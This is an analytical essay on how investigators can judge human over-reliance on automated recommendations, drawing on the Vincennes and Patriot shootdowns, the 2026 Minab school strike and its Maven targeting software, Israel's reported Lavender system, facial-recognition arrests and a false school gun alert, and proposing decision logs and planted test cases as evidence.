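On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack, according to ADST (2014), an American association that collects diplomats' recollections. The crew fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner.

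The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers for air defence, recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's statements for the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his findings with the first public account, given by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last row of the table comes from the fact-checking site Snopes.

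| | First account, or what the crew recalled | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving | 10,000 feet and climbing |
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Transponder signal | Mode II, a military code | Only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use |

The tapes showed that Aegis had measured the aircraft's height correctly, contrary to the operators' accounts. The crew themselves identified the aircraft as an F-14, so they had not trusted wrong automated advice. Under-reliance doesn't fit well either, because the tapes do not show that anyone read the correct height and chose to disbelieve it.

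Fogarty had to infer why crew members reported a descent. He thought one sailor's report of a military code had convinced others that they faced a fighter, and that under stress they unconsciously distorted later readings to fit an attack. He called this "scenario fulfillment". He also suggested that the operator may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground, by leaving the equipment querying the area around the airport after the airliner had moved on.

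The tapes are consistent with his explanation of the reported descent but cannot confirm it, because they recorded the figures on the display and not how a sailor interpreted them. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma described another possibility in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (2001). The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. A sailor who entered the old number would have correctly read the altitude of the wrong aircraft, and the error would have come from data handling rather than misperception.

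The displays also made the error easier to make, because an operator had to compare successive height readings on a small screen to tell a climb from a descent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the devices that display critical information on approaching targets.

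The nearby frigate USS Sides provides a rough substitution test. Its captain watched the same aircraft and judged it no threat. But his ship was not exchanging fire with gunboats, and Crowe calculated that the Vincennes's captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The comparison shows that it was possible to judge the aircraft correctly, but not that most crews under attack would have done so.

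The airliner's silence was weaker evidence than the crew thought, because an innocent airliner could easily have failed to reply. Snopes reports four calls on a military emergency frequency and three on a civilian one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner was most likely to answer.

Crowe and Carlucci said that negligence did not cause the mistakes, and the Navy disciplined nobody. Before the report came out, Time had described leaked findings that blamed the sailors rather than Aegis. The radar worked, but a system can record the right height and still show it in a way that makes mistakes likely.

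### The Patriot battery and Tornado ZG710

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, as it returned to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members were killed. The battery's software had wrongly classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions) apparently heading for the battery.

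Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, in 2004. According to the summary, the American crew sent an electronic query to the aircraft's identification equipment and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence.

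The board found several causes outside the crew's control:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.
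- The crew had completed their training, but it concentrated on generic threats and did not teach them to recognise false alarms.

Patriot crews also learned to react quickly and trust the system. Firing on the friendly aircraft was therefore a clear commission error but a doubtful case of over-reliance. The crew checked with an electronic query, and the result agreed with the software. The query was less independent than it looked, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment doesn't reply and neither does a missile, but the crew had no way to tell the two apart.

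The crew could have waited, and the board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the track was a missile. Whether to wait therefore depended on how likely the classification was to be wrong, and the people who had set the criteria were much better placed to estimate that than a crew with a minute to decide.

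The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole campaign and counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot also shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, killing the pilot. In total, two of its eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a small rate of misclassification could produce more false threats than real ones. The panel found that the system was largely automatic, that crews learned to trust its software, and that crews needed more control over the system.

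John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, analysed these incidents after the Army's air defence commander asked him to examine the crews' vigilance and their trust in the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he put much of the responsibility on the Army. It had automated engagement without considering what that left the operators to do, and had trained them in routine drills. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army had not fixed the fault or prepared crews for it. Like Bainbridge, he doubted that people can supervise a machine for long and then step in at short notice.

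His account explains why crews in general would accept a false classification, but it says less about the people at the console that night. The published British summary includes no console log or testimony from them, so a reader can't tell whether they doubted the classification, discussed it or simply carried out the drill. A finding that they trusted the software rests on their training, orders and the fact that they fired.

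### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

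US Central Command, which carried out the attack, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir Technologies software that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and process targets. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Their account goes much further than anything the US government has said on the record. The public remark about AI in the table is a general one by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, reported in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

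| Subject | On the record | Unnamed officials, as reported by Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The incident is under investigation | Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible |
| The data | No published finding | The target entry still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility |
| Time | No published finding | An order for an overwhelming assault, with over 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours, cut the time for finalising targets |
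| The role of AI | AI helped staff process data quickly, and people made the final decisions | Some Centcom staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence |
| Review for civilian harm | No published finding | Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site, after cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one |

The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

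Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its statement does not contradict the officials' account. If Maven was never meant to detect outdated intelligence, staff who expected it to had misunderstood what it checked, much as the UCSF nurse misunderstood her barcode scanner. Bloomberg could not establish where the expectation came from. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that staff's understanding of such tools often differs from what the contract describes.

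Blaming AI and staff cuts may suit officials who want to draw attention away from the people who approved the target, and Palantir has a clear interest in blaming the data. Reports disagree about which software mattered. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing this target.

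As of early December 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the airstrike on an Iranian school. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says NPR confirmed that a preliminary review had found the US responsible. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing.

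### Over-reliance, bad data or too little time

The officials blame a combination of outdated intelligence, haste and over-reliance, and all three may have contributed. But each requires a different remedy and should leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What investigators should find if it is right | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Nothing that reviewers could readily open contradicted the database, and careful reviewers would have approved the site too | The entry was wrong and the 2019 note was elsewhere, but satellite images showed the changes |
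| Too little time | The same staff re-checked old entries when they had longer, and stopped as the deadline approached | Officials describe the compression, but not the time spent on this site |
| Over-reliance | Reviewers had recent images and time to look at them, and left the check to Maven | Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated data, but nobody has said whether they handled this site |

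The last gap is serious because a belief among "some" Centcom staff explains the strike only if the people who approved this target shared it. Investigators could check this by looking at training material and messages written before the attack, and by reconstructing what each reviewer saw on screen, including the date of any image. They could also ask whether Maven had ever flagged an outdated entry. If it had done so several times, staff had some reason to think it always would, and they would have been reassured when it didn't flag Minab.

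Investigators could also take a sample of equally old entries for other targets and compare how many reviewers had updated with and without Maven. If staff caught outdated entries just as rarely before Maven arrived, over-reliance on the software explains little. After the strike, Palantir added functions to re-examine underlying intelligence, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. That suggests a systematic check was possible, but it doesn't show that a person could have done the same in the time available.

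The Patriot crew also had to act quickly against what looked like an incoming missile, whereas the Minab target was a fixed building on a list for an attack whose date the United States chose. Suppose that one old entry in 1,000 has become a civilian building, that a strike on such a building kills 20 people on average, and that an hour's work on each entry catches four in five of these errors. Checking 1,000 old entries would then prevent 16 deaths on average, and 50 analysts could finish in 20 hours each. A delay might have lost the advantage of surprise, and commanders are entitled to weigh that. But if haste is the explanation, it reflects more on the people who set the timetable than on the reviewers who worked to it.

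Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence went unheeded before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If they are right, some senior officers knew that target data might be out of date. Staff who received those warnings could hardly claim that the lack of an alert from Maven had convinced them the data was current, though staff who never heard the warnings could.

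### How armed forces investigate their own operations

An American military inquiry usually begins when a commander appoints an officer to establish the facts. Under the Army's general rules, a finding needs only to be more likely true than not, and the commander can accept, change or reject it. Senior commanders then add their own comments. In the Vincennes case, Carlucci approved the findings "as modified by the subsequent endorsers" and directed Centcom to withdraw an administrative censure. Readers of the final version have to separate the investigator's findings from his superiors' decisions.

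The commander who orders an inquiry may also have an interest in its result. Cooper ordered the Minab inquiry, and his own command carried out the strike. The findings may still be right, and the officials' criticism of Centcom staff suggests that the investigators did not simply protect them. But an investigator may find it easier to criticise a junior analyst than a timetable set by the commander who will receive the report, or by that commander's superiors.

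A military inquiry can establish facts without examining misconduct. American military law requires investigators to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them, and a suspect can then refuse to answer. An inquiry limited to facts may therefore get fuller answers, but it leaves the question of blame unresolved. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general recommended better information sharing and better assessment of whether civilians were present, but left accountability to the chain of command, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Pentagon later decided not to punish anyone.

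A recent Army inquiry shows the same limits, although it did not concern automated advice. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. An official said the investigators had focused on facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach, according to WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. The inquiry's report recommended no discipline but, like a hospital review that criticises nobody, it does not clear the people involved.

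CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages that is not public. More than 50 pages are blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The Army concluded that it had made every effort to prevent deaths, but the report also includes sworn statements in which some soldiers described shortcomings. Without those statements, readers could not have seen that the conclusion was open to dispute. A published summary of the Minab inquiry that left out the reviewers' statements would not allow that comparison. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so such statements may exist.

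Some secrecy is justified because a full account of how staff choose targets could help an enemy. But the details an outsider needs to judge reliance, such as what the software displayed and how often it was wrong, are often the ones armed forces most want to protect.

### Feasible precautions and reasonable belief

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. States generally read "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Article 52 requires attackers to presume that a school or other normally civilian building has no military use if there is doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023, its Law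 of War Manual has also required commanders to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Courts and armed forces judge a decision on the information available at the time. The principle goes back to an American tribunal at Nuremberg, which in 1948 acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were pursuing him, and the tribunal judged him on the situation as it honestly appeared to him. Later judgments also require the decision to be reasonable. In *Galić* (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

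By that standard the Patriot crew have a strong defence, because they had a minute to decide, a query had gone unanswered and they had no other source to consult. The Minab case is harder and depends largely on whose information counts. The American government had the 2019 note, but the people reviewing the target may not have had access to it. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them. A note in an unconnected system might not count as reasonably available, but a commercial satellite image of a soccer pitch probably would. A government that stores a correction where its targeters can't find it may have failed to take feasible precautions, even if every individual reviewer acted reasonably.

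In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check the target before hitting the school, the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The report is not binding, according to the Hindustan Times. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a failure by a state does not establish what any one operator knew.

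### Can uncritical acceptance be reckless?

Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would. Recklessness usually requires that the person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway. Ordinary negligence is not enough for most war crimes. In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts people as acting wilfully if they accept that a result may happen, even if they are not certain of it, but not if they merely fail to foresee it. The judges in *Galić* adopted that reading.

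Operators seem to meet this definition if they approve a system's targets without reading them, despite knowing that it often marks civilians by mistake and having time to check. It is enough that they recognised the danger and went ahead, even if they did not want any civilian to die. This argument gained attention after press reports in 2024 about Lavender, an Israeli system for marking suspected militants.

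Automation bias makes the case harder to prove. If operators trust a system so completely that they never consider that it might be wrong, they have not consciously accepted a risk. Complete trust may therefore be a better defence than partial trust. A general warning that the software makes mistakes would help a prosecutor show what the operators knew, but it would not prove that they had the risk in mind when they approved the target. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, most students followed false alarms after such a warning.

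Prosecutors can reply that some operators deliberately avoid finding out. An analyst who declines to open a recent image because it might delay the strike has at least suspected a problem. Evidence of that suspicion would have to come from messages, witnesses or a pattern of dismissing warnings, because the approval looks the same whether the operator trusted the system blindly or was indifferent.

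The International Criminal Court has a stricter standard for guilt. Its statute punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians and normally requires intent and knowledge. In 2021, Marta Bo, an international lawyer, examined whether that offence could cover people who use autonomous weapons while aware of the risk to civilians. Interpreting it to include conscious risk-taking would close part of the gap in responsibility, but stretching the word "intentionally" that far is controversial. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

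National military law can punish less serious fault. The American military code covers dereliction of duty, which can be simple negligence, and involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence, which is carelessness that disregards foreseeable harm to others. A court-martial could therefore convict an operator for skipping a required check without deciding whether the operator had committed a war crime. It would still have to find that the check was part of the operator's duty, that there was time to make it and, for manslaughter, that skipping it caused the deaths.

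The case for recklessness may be stronger against commanders than against operators. An analyst may not know how many entries are outdated, but a commander has several reasons to recognise the danger if they receive warnings that the data are old, remove the staff who review civilian harm and then shorten the deadline. For Minab, the reports do not show that any one commander did all three, and the statements that could settle this are in an unpublished file.

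## What can decision logs show when nobody observed the operator?

A military targeter, a police analyst or a baggage screener usually works without a voice recorder or a camera tracking their eyes. After something goes wrong, secrecy rules or a lawyer's advice may keep them from giving an interview. But the software they used may have logged every decision. Investigators can learn a good deal from such a log about how someone generally reviewed recommendations, but much less about why they approved a particular one.

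### Time, files and workload

Most logs show how long a case was open before the decision. To interpret that figure, investigators need to know the shortest time in which anyone could have inspected the evidence. They can time experienced colleagues on the same files and use the fastest result, since an average would wrongly implicate people who read quickly. Suppose the quickest reviewer in the freight office needs fifteen seconds to reach the safety sheet and read its hazard line. The reviewer who approved the pallet after eleven seconds cannot have read the sheet during that review. A longer time would not show that the reviewer had read it.

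A short decision time suggests neglect only if a proper inspection takes longer. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports that airport officers decide within seconds whether an image shows a prohibited item, which is normal for the job. Whether the times vary can be more revealing. A reviewer who spends eleven seconds on both a one-page file and a forty-page file is probably not reading the longer one.

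If the system records which source files a reviewer opened, investigators can calculate a verification score like the one Bahner and colleagues used. Like a hospital audit log, this score shows that a reviewer opened a file but not whether they read it.

A heavy workload can make proper checking impossible. If each case takes five minutes to check, 200 cases would take almost 17 hours, which is longer than a ten-hour shift.

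Fatigue is harder to assess. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. Detection fell by only 2% at first, then declined faster. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray inspection at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. Fatigue more plausibly explains an error by an analyst six hours into a shift than one by a screener in the eleventh minute, but the airport figures don't show how much more.

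Messages between reviewers are the nearest substitute for an interview, and the reviewers wrote them before knowing the outcome. A message such as "just clear the queue, it's always right" would be good evidence of what its sender believed. A lack of written doubts is weak evidence that the reviewers had none if they sat in the same room and could talk.

### When a reviewer never rejects anything

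Suppose that 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong and that a careful reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. This reviewer rejects 5% of all recommendations, so the chance of approving any one of them is 0.95. The chance of approving 200 in a row is

0.95^200 ≈ 0.000035, or about 0.004%

That is roughly one in 28,500. It would be smaller still if the reviewer sometimes rejected good recommendations by mistake.

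A reviewer who approves everything unread will always produce 200 approvals in 200 cases, so that record is very strong evidence that the reviewer was not catching half of the errors. It doesn't prove that the reviewer caught none. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the true rejection rate could be as high as 1.5%. If 10% of the cases contained errors, the reviewer could have been catching up to 15% of them.

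The calculation depends on several assumptions, and each of them can fail.

| Situation | Chance that a careful reviewer rejects none of 200 |
|---|---|
| 10% wrong, half of the errors caught, all cases independent | 0.004% |
| Only 1% of recommendations are wrong | 37% |
| The files reveal so little that a careful reviewer catches one error in ten | 13% |
| Recommendations come in batches of 20 that are right or wrong together, and the reviewer catches or misses a whole batch | 60% |
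| A colleague has already removed nine in ten of the wrong recommendations | 33% |

Investigators have to find out how often the system was wrong, whether its errors shared a cause, and who handled the cases earlier. They also need to know how the log treats a case that a reviewer left undecided or sent back with a question. If the log records only approvals and formal rejections, a reviewer who returned every doubtful case would appear to have approved everything.

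Even when all the assumptions hold, the result describes how the operator reviewed recommendations overall and can't show how they reviewed a particular one. They might have approved 199 recommendations unread and studied the fatal one closely. A single approval is also weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful reviewer approves 95% of recommendations and a careless one approves 100%. Even if investigators know that the recommendation was wrong, a careless reviewer is only twice as likely to have approved it, because a careful one misses half of the errors.

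Colleagues' records help to interpret the pattern. If only one reviewer in thirty never rejects anything, that reviewer needs to explain why, but if none of the thirty ever rejects anything, the cause is more likely to be the screen, the instructions or the workload.

### The reported use of Lavender

In +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers described how the army chose targets early in the war in Gaza. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. Officers knew that about 10% of the targets were errors.

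The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this in a statement to The Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The directives show what analysts were supposed to do, so they don't contradict officers who say practice was different. The denial about prediction is harder to accept because, in a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or another system based on the same technology, but it could not document when and where the army used such tools in Gaza, or how far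 the army combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that nobody can fully verify the press reports unless the army gives access to its systems.

The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own practice, although a later article in +972 Magazine attributes it to "intelligence officers". The officer, B., also said that he had "zero added value as a human". He had little to gain from admitting this, so it is fairly credible evidence about him, but not about everyone else. The officers' accounts also don't fully agree. According to the investigation, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two.

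Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, it doesn't show that B. was inattentive. He said the only check required for a junior target was to confirm that it was a man, and that listening to a voice was enough. Twenty seconds is plenty of time for that. According to B., the most common mistake was targeting a man who was using a militant's phone, such as the militant's son or older brother. An officer who listened with complete attention would have approved that target too, because the check could not reveal the error.

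This also undermines the approval-rate calculation. If the required check catches almost none of the errors, a long run of approvals can't distinguish careful officers from careless ones. The calculation isn't possible anyway, because the number of targets officers rejected isn't public.

The workload suggests that people above B. chose the short check. Checking 60 targets takes 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, but 30 hours at half an hour each. Officers described constant pressure to produce more targets, and one defended the practice by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and time. The officers also said that the army had in effect asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order.

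That does not make the reliance reasonable. With one target in ten wrong and lives at stake, a longer check would be worth the time even if it caught only a small share of the errors. By their own account, the officers knew the machine made mistakes and went ahead anyway, so they weren't trusting it blindly. Their knowledge of the errors would matter to a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness. But if the account is right, whoever decided that confirming a target's sex was enough deserves more criticism than the officers who did it.

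The 10% error rate, which came from a manual check of several hundred randomly selected targets, is also uncertain. A sample of 300 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%, so sample size is not the main problem. B. said the army lowered the score required for an attack on days without enough targets, which would have let in more doubtful cases than the sample contained. The investigation is also inconsistent about what the 90% accuracy measures. In one place it describes accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas", and in another it treats the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might count as affiliated without being a fighter.

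### How airports measure detection

Airports face a similar lack of evidence. Bombs and guns are so rare in baggage that a screener's ordinary record shows very little about whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was fictitious. If the screener doesn't respond in time, it displays a message that they missed it. Over months, airports can use these results to measure each screener's detection rate.

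The idea predates airport security. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 discussion by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about applying it to people who monitor radar. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that regulators in many countries now require it at airports, and that managers use it to identify officers who detect too few threats. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its officers this way as part of their daily work, according to its *Threat Image Projection*.

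A fair record needs many tests. Four years of data from a European airport cover about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. They suggest that about 100 projections per person are enough to rank screeners reasonably consistently, provided the threats are hard enough that screeners miss more than one in ten on average. The results also predicted how screeners performed in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

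Covert tests alone could not have produced such a record, because 474 screeners had only 1,184 tests among them, or two or three each. *Aviation Security*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), also cautions that covert tests cannot be the only measure of an individual screener's performance.

If a real gun gets through, investigators can compare the miss with the screener's record. Someone who normally finds 85% of projected guns will miss about one in seven, so one miss is weak evidence of neglect. If that person's rate had fallen to 50% in the same week, investigators should look for a reason. If most colleagues also miss guns of that type at that angle, the gun may have been hard to detect.

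Some projected images look artificial, so screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. Investigators also need the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate, because a screener who flagged every bag would have a detection rate of 100%.

### Planting test cases among military targets

Armed forces could in principle do something similar with target lists by adding files that contain a known flaw, such as a building entry that a recent satellite image contradicts, and recording whether reviewers reject them. Investigators could learn a lot from each planted file, because they would already know that the recommendation is wrong and that the flaw is visible in the file. A careful reviewer who catches half of such errors would have a 0.003% chance of missing 15 in a row. Fifteen planted files are therefore about as informative as the 200 ordinary ones in the approval-rate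 calculation, and they require no assumption about the system's overall error rate.

Testing reviewers with planted targets is much riskier than testing airport screeners with projected guns. If a screener misses a projected gun, the software reveals that it was fictitious, and the passenger's bag is no more dangerous than before. But when a reviewer approves a planted target, a safeguard has to stop the approval before it reaches a weapon, and a fault in that safeguard could kill people. Running the tests in a separate copy of the system would be safer, although reviewers who know they are in an exercise may take more care than usual.

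Realistic files are also hard to make. A careful analyst who searches other databases for an invented militant will find no trace of him, and may reject the file because it looks fake rather than because of the planted flaw. Using real cases that later turned out to be wrong would avoid this problem, if reviewers didn't remember them. The tests should also include valid targets, so a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything.

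Planted cases would work well for a list of buildings that staff compile over weeks, but they would be dangerous in a Patriot battery, where a crew might have a minute to decide whether a missile is real and could lose time wondering whether it was a test.

### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police facial-recognition software compares a face, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns a ranked list of people who look similar. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft of watches from a shop that he had not committed. A facial-recognition search had returned 243 candidates, and an old driving-licence photograph of Williams was ninth on the list. Detectives put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him.

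Like the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty, the line-up was not an independent check. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then compared his photograph with her memory of the same video. Anyone who looked enough like the thief to come up in the search was likely to be picked from the line-up.

A log of the search would show who chose the ninth candidate and whether anyone considered the first eight. The rest of the case file would show what detectives did between the match and the arrest, such as checking where the suspect had been. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments had arrested people after matches without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. These arrests are stronger evidence of over-reliance than a short review time, because a detective would normally have documented the missing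 step. They don't give an error rate, because there is no public count of how many matches police pursue or drop.

Sometimes the file doesn't mention the software. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The sworn statement behind the warrant attributed his identification to a "credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. A judge relying on that statement alone would not have known to ask how reliable the match was.

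Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Investigators there can now compare an arrest with a written rule instead of arguing about how much checking was reasonable.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew guns on Taki Allen, a Kenwood High School student who had been holding a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns, issued an alert. Two school safety officials and a police official reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.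 The first officer arrived at 7:23.

The reviewers had correctly rejected bad advice within two minutes, so an inquiry that examined only their decisions would have found nothing wrong. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education looked beyond those decisions and found that the alert had gone to 15 people. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message, which the principal noticed only after police had cleared the school grounds.

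The principal was therefore paying attention to the alert, and may have missed the cancellation for that reason. Whether this was over-reliance is debatable. Fewer than 1% of Omnilert's alerts had required a call to police, and administrators were supposed to work with the central safety staff. But the principal did try to contact those staff, and waiting would have been dangerous if the gun had been real. The school system told investigators that principals had received in-person training before Omnilert went live, but supplied no attendance logs. An inquiry can't fairly criticise someone for ignoring a procedure without evidence that they were taught it.

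As in Reid's case, information was also lost before it reached the officers. They were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which did not reveal that the report came from software or that three people had already dismissed it. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

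### The smallest useful record

A fairly short record would settle much of what remains unknown in these cases. For each recommendation, it would contain:

1. What the reviewer saw, along with the software version, the score and the threshold in force that day.
2. When the case opened, which source files the reviewer opened, and when the reviewer decided.
3. The decision, including cases that the reviewer deferred or sent back, and a brief reason for any rejection.
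4. Who received the recommendation or a cancellation, and when each person opened it.

The organisation should also record how many cases it assigned per shift, and have other people re-examine a random sample of recommendations without seeing the original decisions. Without an estimate of how often the recommendations are wrong, investigators can't tell whether 200 approvals in a row are suspicious. In a small random share of cases, operators could enter their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, which would help to show whether the advice changed their decisions.

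Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. They propose extending it to require auditable outputs and a named person accountable for each engagement. They also want a readable record of the software's reasoning. This record would help investigators find out why a recommendation was wrong, but investigators would still need to know what evidence the reviewer opened.

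The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns that software can merge several analyses into one proposal that a person can only approve or reject. Reviewers may then have no separate analyses to open, and the log would contain little more than a click. The ICRC recommends that users have another source of information to compare with the output, and enough time to compare them. If designers followed that advice, the log could show whether reviewers made the comparison.

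Secrecy is the most serious objection. The record would contain intelligence sources, and an enemy could learn even from totals how fast a force selects targets. A military could keep the record classified and store a sealed copy with an inspector outside the chain of command, so that the officers under investigation could not alter it. The public would still depend on the government to release the findings, which it has not done for Minab. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, acknowledge that researchers without privileged access also have difficulty identifying a system's precise role in a particular use of force.

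Staff may also resent having their work timed, and they have reason to worry that managers will use the times to punish slow reviewers long before any inquiry needs the record. Recording only case decisions, without cameras or keystroke monitoring, would be less intrusive. Rules could also keep individual times from managers unless an inquiry asks for them. The record can also protect reviewers, because it would show that an employer had assigned 17 hours of checking to a ten-hour shift.

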